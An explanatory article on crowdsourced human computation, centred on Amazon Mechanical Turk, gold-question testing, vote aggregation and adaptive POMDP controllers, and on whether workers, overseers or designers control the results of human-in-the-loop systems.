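# Human-in-the-loop systems and who controls the whole

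## How a system that sends tasks to people works

Human computation is computation done by people. In its modern form, software sends small tasks to many people over the internet, collects their answers and combines them by a rule into one result. People have used such systems to label photographs for training image-recognition programs, transcribe recordings and screen social media posts. People do the thinking at every step, but most see only their own small part of the work. Scholars, companies and courts disagree about who, if anyone, controls the final result.

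In their 2011 book *Human Computation*, Law and von Ahn define computation as the mapping of an input to an output by an explicit, finite set of instructions. In human computation, people follow the instructions. The practice is older than the electronic computer, and "computer" was once a job title. Three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's comet in 1758. In 1938 the Mathematical Tables Project employed more than 450 people who had no skill in mathematics. They could produce mathematical tables because someone else had already split the formulas into sums simple enough for them. Human computers often worked from a "computing plan", a sheet of paper with an instruction for every step. To catch mistakes, two of them sometimes did the same sum separately while a third person compared the results.

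Crowdsourcing recruits people through an open call that anyone may answer. A firm that hires a fixed staff through interviews and then sends them tasks by software runs a human computation system, by Law and von Ahn's definition, without crowdsourcing. They distinguish human computation from looser forms of online collaboration by its "explicit control", meaning that the designer decides which operations the job needs and in what order, who gets each one, and how people are to perform it. They grant that Wikipedia has rules too, so the difference is one of degree.

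### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known platform for such work, opened in November 2005. Amazon first built it to label the product data on its own retail site, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). The name comes from a chess-playing "automaton" of 1769, a wooden figure in a turban with a chess master hidden inside. *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, presented the service as reversing the usual roles, since a program could now give a person a task and wait for the answer. In Amazon's patent *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, a computer splits a task, such as comparing images, into subtasks and sends them to a central server. The server passes them to people at their own computers, receives the answers, and generates a result based at least partly on them.

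The platform involved three parties. A requester (a person, a firm or, on some newer marketplaces, a software agent) commissions tasks. A worker, also called an annotator if they label data, carries them out. The operator, in this case Amazon, runs the platform and can change its rules. Amazon called a task a HIT, short for "human intelligence task". Law and von Ahn report that nine in ten HITs paid less than ten cents, and typical ones involved classifying an image or transcribing a recording. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one time. She was one of them, and relied on the platform as a full-time job after an illness forced her to work from home.

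Requesters alone decided whether work was good enough to pay for. In mid-2026, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* gave them 30 days to approve or reject it, and offered workers who disagreed with a rejection only one remedy, writing to the requester. The *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection, but a rejection cancelled the payment, and Amazon declined to settle disputes. The requester also owned the work as soon as the worker did it. Amazon stated in the same agreement that it had "no control over the quality, safety, or legality of Tasks".

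Requesters are vulnerable too, because they cannot watch people work and a worker who does badly can leave with few consequences, as *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) points out. It also notes that requesters face few penalties for refusing to pay for good work.

Requesters also saw more than workers did. A worker saw a list of the tasks open to her, the instructions, the reward and a timer. The requester saw the answers of everyone who had worked on the job. The FAQs mention no screen where a worker could see other people's answers or the result they went into. Under the FAQs, she could share a task's content only with the requester, or with Amazon to report abuse. If she wrote to a requester about a rejection, the requester received her name and e-mail address.

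Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported, and permanently closed the platform on September 30. Under the closure notice in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions, and any they left undecided would be approved automatically. Sending tasks to people this way does not depend on Mechanical Turk, which Law and von Ahn in 2011 already counted as one of many crowdsourcing platforms.

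### From a job to a result, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a company that runs a social network has 10,000 posts and wants to know which to take down. It hires workers through a crowdsourcing platform, asks three of them about each post, and uses the results to train a program that will judge later posts by itself. The company is the requester, and the firm that runs the platform is the operator. The software and people that turn the posts into results make up the pipeline.

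**Dividing the job.** The company makes each post a separate question, "remove or keep?". It could instead have asked one group whether a post contains a threat and a second group whether the threat is serious. Many pipelines run in stages like that, with one worker's output becoming the next worker's input. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on such designs and sorts the subtasks into a few recurring kinds, including generating, evaluating, improving and merging. Engineers now use the same patterns to link calls to language models, and the survey uses the word "worker" for both people and models.

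Someone at the company writes a page explaining which posts count as abusive, with a few examples. Each post has two buttons below it, "remove" and "keep". There is no button for "unsure" or "it depends who is speaking", so a worker with doubts must choose one of the two or hand the task back.

On Mechanical Turk, a requester could restrict a task to people in a particular country or to people whose past work had an approval rate above some threshold. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018) gives 97% as an example. Amazon also had its own filter, the "Masters" qualification, which it granted and withdrew using statistical models. Workers could not apply for it. Workers chose from the tasks open to them, whereas other systems send each task to the worker who seems most suitable.

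**Collecting the answers.** Three workers judge each post separately, which makes 30,000 answers for the 10,000 posts. People misread, get tired or click through without looking, and one careless answer does less damage when the post has two others.

**Scoring the workers.** The company mixes in some posts that its own staff have already labelled. These are called gold questions. They look like all the other tasks, but the requester has set their answers in advance and uses them to score the workers. Most internet users have answered one in the security check reCAPTCHA. As Law and von Ahn describe it, reCAPTCHA showed two distorted words, and the software had the answer to only one. Anyone who typed that word correctly passed as human, and the software then treated their reading of the other word, which came from a scanned book, as more likely to be correct.

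AWS's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a job on Mechanical Turk very close to the invented one. A requester wants photos screened for inappropriate content and puts 20 into each task, including five with known answers. A worker who gets at least four of those five right passes; otherwise, the task goes to another person. According to AWS's *Assignment Review Policies*, software checks the answers against the requester's key as soon as a worker submits them.

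**Combining the answers.** Aggregation is the rule that turns several answers into one result. The company uses majority vote, so two "remove" answers out of three take a post down, and with three voters and two options there is never a tie. More elaborate rules give extra weight to workers who seem more reliable. Mechanical Turk could automate this step too. According to AWS's *HIT Review Policies*, the software looked for a majority answer and could then approve the work that agreed with it, so workers could be paid for matching one another without anyone on the requester's side reading the answers. Answers had to match exactly, so even a wrong capital letter or punctuation mark made two answers count as different.

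**Using the result.** The company now uses its 10,000 labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. The classifier then sorts posts that no worker has seen. Image recognition was developed with this kind of data. The organisers of a 2010 contest in classifying photographs supplied a training set of 1.2 million images, and Law and von Ahn report that several Mechanical Turk workers had checked each one.

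### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Engineers and lawyers both speak of a "human in the loop", but they often mean different people. For an engineer, the human is usually a component of the system. Vaughan uses the phrase in this sense for systems that transcribe speech in real time or cluster data by drawing on human knowledge that software lacks. The software sends a person a question and uses the answer in its next step. Kittur and colleagues go further and liken each worker in a crowdsourcing market to a processor in a distributed computer.

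In the other sense, the human is an overseer, whose job is to check, approve or stop what the system puts out. An example is a bank employee who must sign off before software can refuse a loan. She needs to see the proposed decision and some of the grounds for it, and she needs the authority to say no, while a component needs neither. The workers in the social media case are all components, since each supplies one answer and none can halt a removal. If the company hired a moderator to look at the classifier's decisions before they took effect, with power to reverse them, that moderator would be an overseer.

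A system can have thousands of people doing tasks and nobody controlling the whole, so saying that there is a human in the loop does not establish whether anyone is in control. Job titles do not establish this either. AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* offered the same pool of workers for labelling data and for "human review" of a system's output. A reviewer whose verdict is only one more vote in an aggregation is still a component, whatever the service calls the work.

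### What it means to control such a system

A party controls something to the extent that a different choice by that party would foreseeably have changed it. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and several parties can each have some. Unpredictable effects don't count as control. If a worker's internet connection fails, that may change who picks up her task, and perhaps the label too, but nobody could have predicted how.

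Controlling one thing does not always mean controlling another, so it helps to separate three levels in a pipeline. A school-leaving exam has all three.

- **The single answer.** An examiner reads an essay and gives it 14 points out of 20. Had she decided on 12, the mark would have been 12.
- **The rules that turn answers into results.** The exam board decides how many examiners read each essay, whether to average their marks, and where the pass mark lies. By raising the pass mark it can fail a thousand more candidates without altering anyone's marking.
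- **The purpose the results serve.** The education ministry decides whether the results will admit pupils to university or rank the schools they came from.

In the social media case, each worker controls her own click but has less control over what happens to the post. Her vote decides the outcome only when the other two workers disagree with each other, and she cannot see whether they do. The company sets the rules. If it required three "remove" votes instead of two, every post with a two-to-one majority for removal would stay up, even though no worker had changed her vote. The company also chose what the labels are used for, and it could use the same labels for something else, such as deciding which posts may appear next to advertisements.

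Law and von Ahn's "explicit control" is control at the level of rules, which set what operations are done, in what order, by whom and how. Their scheme takes the problem to be solved as given. But the purpose of the work can differ from anything the people doing it have in mind, as with reCAPTCHA. Its users wanted an e-mail account or a concert ticket, and they controlled what they typed but had no say in what it was for. By Law and von Ahn's count, more than 750 million of them had helped to digitise books, and most did not realise it.

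The three levels also help assess Amazon's claim that it had no control over the tasks on its platform. The claim is believable at the level of single answers, since requesters wrote the tasks and workers answered them, but not at the level of rules. Amazon limited how many tasks a person could do in a day, set the 30-day window for rejecting work and ran the models that picked out "Master" workers. A different choice on any of these would have changed who did the work or when they were paid, and Amazon could foresee that.

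## The view that the person at the decision point is in control

A decision point is a place in a process where someone can approve, change or stop a result before it takes effect. The most familiar view of human-in-the-loop systems is that the person at the decision point is in control. Software may gather the facts and recommend an answer, but the result can't take effect without that person's approval.

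Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds a strict form of this view. Once launched, such weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports his position that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. One reason for requiring this is that someone who plans an attack a week ahead cannot know who will be standing next to the target when it happens.

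Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, applied a more hopeful version of this view to whole systems. In his 1999 book *Weaving the Web* he looked forward to "social machines", in which people would do the creative work and the machine would do the administration. The term now covers any system in which people and software interact through a standard interface and together do one job. Wikipedia, founded two years after the book, comes close to what he hoped for. Volunteers write the articles and argue about them, while software stores every version. If software only does the administration, people control the output. The workers in the social media case have much less creative work to do.

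### What a person can add

Rule-writers have to work before the cases arrive, and a person on the spot can notice what they did not foresee. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a program that calculates the risk of a treatment. The calculation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can disregard the program's figure. Similarly, a woman might post a threat she has received and ask what to do about it. The words are abusive, but a moderator can see that she is the victim, even if nobody at the company foresaw such a case.

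A person can also give reasons. Someone who has lost a job or a parole hearing needs to know why to decide whether to fight the decision, and even a program's builders sometimes cannot explain how it reached its answer. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. That effect was modest compared with the effect of whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it.

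Finally, a person can refuse. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds had probably reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

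Several things made his refusal possible. His centre's job was to check the satellites' warnings, so doubting them was part of his job. Radar operators also told him they saw no missiles, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, and he believed nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew the system well enough to find the alarm suspiciously clear, since it had passed 28 or 29 checks. No rule limited how long he could think, although he knew every second counted. He also had a telephone line to headquarters.

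Petrov's background may have mattered too. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who had been trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. Even he was "only 50/50", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). A crowdsourcing worker, who works against a timer and risks her pay if the requester disagrees with her, has few of his advantages.

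Petrov clearly controlled his own report, but sources disagree about whether he controlled what happened next. The BBC says a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if he had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), rejects this because at least three layers of command stood above Petrov's centre and the Soviet Union planned to fire only after nuclear explosions on its own soil. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that the leadership would first have had to issue a "preliminary command", which made it possible to send a launch order but was not one itself.

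Podvig also grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The case is good evidence that a person can spot a fault the designers missed and act on it. It is weaker evidence that such a person controls the outcome, because a war would probably have required several other people to make mistakes too.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate over autonomous weapons want to keep "meaningful human control", the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who examine what this requires, deny that being in the loop is enough, since a person's task might consist in "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". She would have control in the sense that nothing happens unless she pushes the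 button, but she would have no basis for deciding whether to push it.

Their account starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the process include machines and other people, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

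The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons had been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A program that distinguished wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail the test while giving correct answers. Most of the wolf photographs it learned from had snow in the background, so it had learned to look for snow. It would have answered "wolf" if shown a husky in the snow.

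The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be the last to act. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink.

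The social media company's pipeline tracks a single worker's reasons poorly. Suppose she recognises a "threat" as a song lyric and clicks "keep". If the other two workers each have a 90% chance, independently, of clicking "remove", they will disagree on only 18 posts in 100, and her reasons will change nothing on the other 82. The pipeline tracks the three workers' reasons better as a group, since the post stays up if at least two of them recognise the lyric. But the classifier that learns from their answers may pick up the wrong pattern, as the wolf program did. If most of the abusive posts contain swearing, it may remove posts just for swearing, even ones that all three workers would have kept.

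Tracing does not lead to the workers either. A worker may not know that the company trains a classifier on her answers, and she has little reason to expect anyone to hold her responsible for what the classifier does a year later.

An overseer, such as a moderator who can reverse the classifier's decisions, comes much closer to being in control. If she sees a reason to keep a post, it stays up. But this only works for the posts that reach her. If the company sends her only the proposed removals, her reasons for removing abusive posts that the classifier missed cannot affect what the pipeline does.

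She meets the tracing condition only if she knows the classifier's weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this condition when nobody in it both understands a system's limits and feels responsible for its use. Programmers may understand a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen if the company's engineers know that their classifier handles jokes badly and leave the moderator to catch the mistakes, while she assumes that they have fixed the problem.

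Even a moderator who meets both conditions controls only part of the system. Besides components and overseers, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people "in command", who determine a system's high-level functioning. The moderator can keep a post from being removed, but the company still sets the system's rules and purpose.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a related distinction from later work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who separate reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send a particular draft, from more distant and general ones. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the distant ones. For example, the pipeline might carry out every decision the moderator makes while users who quote threats to report abuse keep losing their posts, because the guidelines she applies treat a quoted threat like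 any other.

The two conditions give Asaro's view only limited support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that the robotic weapons of their time could not respond to the relevant reasons on an unpredictable battlefield, so a human had to supervise the decision to attack. But they deny that this must always be so. The reasons a system tracks may be those of a designer, a programmer or a legislator, and the person who understands the system may have finished her work long before it acts. On their account, a person is needed at the decision point when nothing earlier in the process can deal with what may come up. They also warn that meaningful human control does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can also have such control.

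### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Whether the person at the decision point needs any power depends on why she is there. Lawmakers who put a human in the loop rarely explain why, according to Crootof and colleagues, who list nine possible roles. One person may fill several of them.

A person in a *corrective* role has to be able to change the result. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' effect, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. But a reviewer without the power to drop a case could not have corrected any of these errors. A person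 in a *resilience* role also needs power, since a pilot who is there in case the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive must be able to take over.

A person in a *friction* role needs only the power to cause delay. Someone who had to approve every trade that a high-speed trading program proposed would slow the program down even if she approved them all.

Whether *accountability* requires the person at the decision point to have control depends on whether the aim is to hold someone responsible fairly. A physician who takes advice from software but makes the final decision can fairly answer for it. But an organisation can also blame someone who had little power to prevent the harm. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The US Navy charged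 the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

People also disagree about what a *dignitary* role requires. Some would want a human judge to pass sentence even if a program could predict reoffending more accurately. The judge needs no power over the sentence if a human's presence is enough to show the defendant respect, but if respect means that the defendant can contest the decision, someone must be able to act on the objection.

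The remaining four roles require no power over the outcome. An official in a *justificatory* role, who explains to a prisoner why he was denied parole, needs to understand the decision but not to be able to change it. A tax adviser who types a client's figures into a program and explains the result has an *interface* role. A *warm body* role exists to preserve a job, such as that of the driver in a self-driving truck. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* reports that American unions support human-in-the-loop laws partly for this reason. A person in a *stand-in* role is there so that an organisation can show it has done something. For example, a company might appoint a moderator, announce the appointment to the press and give her two seconds to review each post. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

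### What the view has to show

A moderator who can overrule a classifier may still make no difference, or make things worse. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 posts for removal, of which 100 are harmless. One moderator overrules 100 of the removals but chooses them no better than chance. On average, she keeps 10 harmless posts and 90 abusive ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 180. Another moderator keeps only 60 posts, all harmless, and cuts the number of mistakes from 100 to 40.

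Counting reversals is therefore a poor way to judge an overseer, since Petrov is famous for a single refusal. Defenders of the view must show that the person's choice changes outcomes often enough and in the right cases, which means she overrules the system when it is wrong and only then. Experimenters can test this by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of each the overseers reject.

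## The view that the designer and operator are in control

On another view of human-in-the-loop systems, the designer of the pipeline and the operator of the platform control the whole, because they decide which posts reach the moderator, how long she has for each one and what happens to the posts she never sees. The designer usually works for the requester.

Lilly Irani argued for this view in the early 2010s, when she was a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine. She had followed Amazon Mechanical Turk for three years, talking to requesters, going to crowdsourcing conferences and helping to run Turkopticon, a tool for the platform's workers. She found that requesters hardly supervised anyone and relied instead on "lightweight forms of probabilistic control". They gave the same task to several people, kept the most common answer, and stopped sending work to people whose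 answers looked bad.

One large requester, Dahn Tamir, told Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's e-mail cost more than the worker's pay. Software therefore chose the workers, checked their answers and decided whom to pay, which Irani calls "automatic management". She traces it back to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century method in which managers planned a job in detail and gave each worker a small piece of it. In her account, the programmer takes the manager's place on Mechanical Turk but doesn't need to watch anybody.

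Later research supports her description. In *Crowdsourcing Controls*, Robert (2019) reviewed 110 studies and found that 83% used controls on people's output, such as paying only for correct answers, while only 16% used controls on how people worked.

### How requesters manage people they never meet

A requester who divides a job also decides how much of it each person sees. Bragg, Mausam and Weld describe Cascade, a method for getting untrained workers to build a taxonomy (a system of categories) for a large set of items. Each worker may see only a tiny fraction of the items, and none decides the taxonomy's overall shape, yet the result is consistent as a whole and nearly as good as an expert's. In the social media case, a worker who sees one post at a time can't notice that the company is removing far more posts in one dialect than in another, so she can't object to it.

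The size of the pieces matters too. Weld, Mausam and Dai, in *Human Intelligence Needs Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of transcribing a recording. If the requester cuts it into long pieces, the work may slow down because workers often prefer short jobs. If the pieces are very short, workers may make more mistakes because they lack context. If a worker mishears a name in a ten-second clip, the requester might have prevented the error by cutting the recording differently.

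Next, the requester decides who can do the tasks. *Replicating and Scaling up Qualitative Analysis using Crowdsourcing* (2017) used a typical rule, admitting only workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Under such a rule, one requester's rejections can shut a worker out of another's tasks. If requesters have approved 100 of her 105 tasks, her rate is 95%, and ten more rejections bring it down to 87%.

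Some requesters used their own tests. Irani met one who had workers play a version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, because their scores predicted accuracy slightly better than Amazon's approval rate did. Workers who fell below a requester's threshold never saw the task. Sharon Chiarella, an Amazon vice-president, told Irani that knowing so little about workers stopped employers from discriminating by race or gender. That is a fair argument for light control, although many requesters filtered workers by country as a rough proxy for the cultural knowledge a task needed.

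Requesters test people with gold questions while they work and may refuse to pay those who fail. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), each batch of work contained one hidden test question. The researchers paid nothing for the batches they rejected and offered the same tasks to new workers. In the last and smallest round, they accepted every batch regardless of the test results, so workers could be paid for work as poor as work that had gone unpaid in earlier rounds.

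A worker who fails a test can also have her earlier work thrown out. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) reports that when platforms remove a low-performing worker, they typically discard all her answers and have others redo the questions. Irani found that requesters seldom replied personally when workers complained about a rejection. The founder of one crowdsourcing firm told her that he kept complaints in the system because they showed how well the firm's algorithm was managing people. The firm could therefore use a complaint to improve its software even if the worker was never paid.

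Higher pay does not reliably improve the quality of crowd work. Weld and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Watts in which higher pay got workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) found that the evidence varies with the task, since higher pay did raise quality in some studies where extra time or effort could improve the answer. They then had people draw boxes around the faces in photographs, some of which showed as many as 14. Paying by the face, offering a bonus and dividing the task did not improve the boxes. Telling workers how they had done on gold questions as they went along did, and the best version of this feedback made the boxes 7.5% more accurate.

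Large requesters also keep their own records of each worker's performance and use them to decide whom to invite back and whom to block. Weld and colleagues expect requesters to keep most of this information private, because knowing who is good at what gives them an advantage over competitors. A worker with an excellent record at one company then cannot show it to another, and she may not know why a third has stopped giving her work.

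### What a gold question filters for

Gold questions are meant to catch careless people and cheats, but they also catch people who disagree with the requester. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports the default settings of CrowdFlower, then a major crowdsourcing platform. One question in five was gold, and a worker had to get at least 80% of those right. Suppose the social media company uses these settings and checks each worker once, after 100 posts. Twenty of those posts are gold, so a worker needs 16 correct answers to stay.

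Suppose also that the company wants to remove every post with a slur in it, even if the writer is quoting the slur to complain about it, and that such quotations make up 30% of the posts. One worker reads every post carefully but thinks that quoting a slur is not abuse. She agrees with the company's answers on 70% of posts. If p is the share of posts on which a worker agrees with the company, and the gold questions are a random sample, her chance of passing is

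P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. For the careful dissenter, p is 0.7 and the chance is about 24%. A worker who accepts the policy and slips on 5% of posts passes more than 99% of the time. Someone who clicks at random passes about 0.6% of the time.

So the test removes the random clicker, but it also removes three out of four careful dissenters. It can't distinguish those dissenters from people who accept the policy but get 30% of posts wrong because they aren't paying attention.

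This can change the results a great deal. If half the workers start out on each side, about 81% of those who remain after the test will be on the company's side. Suppose the dissenters always vote to keep quoted slurs and the others always vote to remove them. With three randomly chosen voters per post, the majority then removes about 90% of these posts, up from 50% before the test, although no worker has changed her mind. If the company had written the opposite answers into its gold questions, the test would have screened out mostly workers who vote to remove the slurs, and about 90% of the posts would have stayed up.

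Requesters' answers sometimes differ from what most workers think. In *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011) showed 45 workers 20 pairs of picture descriptions and asked which description in each pair was better. Three computer scientists had agreed on the correct answers, but most workers disagreed with them on four pairs. The researchers used the scientists' answers to estimate how reliable each worker was, so siding with the majority on those four pairs lowered a worker's estimated reliability. The scientists may have been right, but the choice between two descriptions is partly a matter of taste.

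The cut-off is often just as much a matter of choice. Bragg and colleagues report that requesters usually set it by "gut instinct". They compare three research teams that had used crowd workers for the same task, identifying relationships stated in a text. One team dropped workers who scored below 80% accuracy on gold questions, another below 85% and the third below 67%, so only the third would have kept a worker who scored 70%.

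Showing workers the correct answers to gold questions can also change how they judge. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues at CrowdFlower and eBay studied how the mix of training questions affected people's judgements of search results. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the choice of examples can bias the answers. A requester can therefore use gold questions to produce agreement as well as to select workers who already agree.

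Hidden tests can fail as well. Bragg and colleagues point out that workers who learn to recognise the gold questions can write a bot that answers those correctly and guesses on the rest. A good score is then not evidence of care or agreement.

### Software that decides when to stop asking

In the systems described so far, people choose the settings and software applies the same ones to every case. Peng Dai, Mausam, Daniel Weld and their colleagues at the University of Washington built software that also decides, case by case, whether to ask another person. They treat the job as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state includes the correct answer. The software keeps a probability for each possible answer, updates these probabilities after every vote, and pays for another vote only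 if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

In a simple case, a post is equally likely to deserve "remove" or "keep", and each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The company wants the software to stop once it is at least 90% sure.

1. The first worker clicks "remove". The probability that "remove" is right rises from 50% to 80%, so the software asks a second person.
2. The second worker also clicks "remove". The probability is now 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 94%.
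3. The software removes the post. The third person never sees it.

If the second worker had clicked "keep", the probability would have gone back to 50% and the software would have asked for another vote. On average, the software uses 2.94 votes per post and gets 94% of posts right. Always taking the majority of three votes gets just under 90% right. For the company's 10,000 posts, the software would make about 590 mistakes instead of 1,040, for slightly less money.

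The 90% line is a shortcut for comparing the expected cost of stopping with that of asking for another vote. Suppose a mistake costs the company a dollar and a vote costs five cents. After one vote, there is a 20% chance of a mistake, so stopping has an expected cost of 20 cents. Continuing until one side leads by two votes costs about 16 cents on average, including the cost of any remaining mistakes, so the software asks again. After two matching votes, stopping has an expected cost of only 6 cents, while the best plan that starts with another vote costs about 10 cents, so the software stops.

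These settings give the company a lot of control over how much each vote counts. If it sets the software to assume that 80% of posts are harmless, a single "keep" vote at the start raises the probability that the post is harmless to 94% and closes the case. A post is taken down only when "remove" votes outnumber "keep" votes by three. The workers don't know that one of them can keep a post up alone but can't take one down alone.

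The requester doesn't need to understand the mathematics to use such a system. In *A Programming Language With a POMDP Inside*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) propose a language in which experts write the underlying models and other people combine them into programs. A requester might only have to state the accuracy she wants and her budget. The experts' assumptions about how workers behave then also shape the result, and the requester may never see those assumptions.

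### What the experiments saved

The team's first live test of this kind of control used a program called TurKontrol. Workers wrote descriptions of 40 pictures in rounds. In each round, one person tried to improve the current description, and others could then vote on whether the new version was better. TurKontrol decided when to hold a vote, how many people to ask and when to stop. The team compared it with TurKit, which followed a fixed procedure of asking for two votes, plus a third if the first two disagreed. The test involved 655 workers.

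Dai and colleagues report that TurKontrol's descriptions scored 11% higher on average than the fixed procedure's for the same money. The fixed procedure cost 28.7% more to reach the same quality. Part of the saving came from skipping votes in the first two rounds, when almost any change was likely to be an improvement. Other workers scored the finished descriptions, so the result didn't depend on the researchers' opinion.

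In *Crowdsourcing Control*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012) tested LazySusan, a program that handles questions with no fixed list of answers, on 134 mathematics questions at about the level of the SAT, the American college entrance test. It got 99.25% right, compared with 95.52% for a majority vote of seven workers, at a slightly lower cost. The paper reports this as an 83.2% reduction in error, which here means one wrong answer instead of six.

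One of those questions asked for the largest odd number that divides 860. Four of the first seven workers answered 43, so a majority vote would have chosen it. According to LazySusan's records, the first three workers to answer 43 had done worse on earlier questions than the two who answered 215. The program asked seven more people and settled on 215, which is correct. It overrode the majority because of a ranking that the workers couldn't see.

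Rankings of this kind can penalize workers who are right. After each question, LazySusan raises its estimate of a worker's ability if she gave the answer it chose and lowers it if she didn't, even when the chosen answer is wrong. In simulations with hard questions and one tempting wrong answer, more votes made the program more confident in that answer. Lin and colleagues say that workers on Mechanical Turk generally didn't behave like the simulated ones.

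The team extended the method to other decisions. Bragg and colleagues report that Deluge, an improved version of Cascade, needed less than 10% of the labour for the most expensive step in building a taxonomy. A later program chose after each answer whether to give a worker a gold question, give her real work, or dismiss her and hire a replacement. Bragg and colleagues scored each correct answer as +1 and set the penalty for a wrong one according to the accuracy the requester wanted. For a target of 90%, the penalty is −9, so a worker who is right exactly 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, before counting her pay, and anyone less accurate counts as a loss. On this scale, the program did up to 111% better than common fixed policies. Bragg and colleagues warn that a program that started without a sensible policy might dismiss good workers while it was still learning.

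*Planning to Control Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Weld, 2015) put the overall saving in labour at 30–85%. All these results come from people testing their own software, and most of the tests were small. Still, they show that a requester can considerably change the quality and cost of the result while using the same pool of workers. The labour saved is also work that people would otherwise have been paid to do.

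### Does the designer depend too much on the workers?

One objection is that designers can't do the work themselves, or they wouldn't have hired anyone. Much of what workers contribute is tacit, meaning they can do it but nobody could write it down as a rule. One picture in the TurKontrol test showed a man squatting in a bathroom with an open toolbox. Workers recognised Gene Hackman in a scene from the film *The Conversation*, in which he plays a man who secretly records people. None of this information was in the requester's instructions.

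But the procedure determined what happened to this knowledge. Workers under the fixed procedure also recognised Hackman, but in their final description he was wondering how to repair the toilet. Dai and colleagues think the fixed procedure probably chose the wrong version in its sixth round, after asking only three voters. At the same stage, TurKontrol collected six unanimous votes. Similarly, a newspaper editor depends on what her reporters find out but still decides what to print.

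Irani answers that a requester needs workers but doesn't depend on any particular one. If one person gives a wrong answer, complains or leaves, another replaces her and the system runs as before. This seems right about individuals, but it wouldn't hold if many workers left together.

The objection does show that designers have limited control. The company can foresee that requiring three "remove" votes instead of two will keep more posts up, but it can't foresee which ones, because it doesn't know how people will read them. It controls the rules much more than the individual answers.

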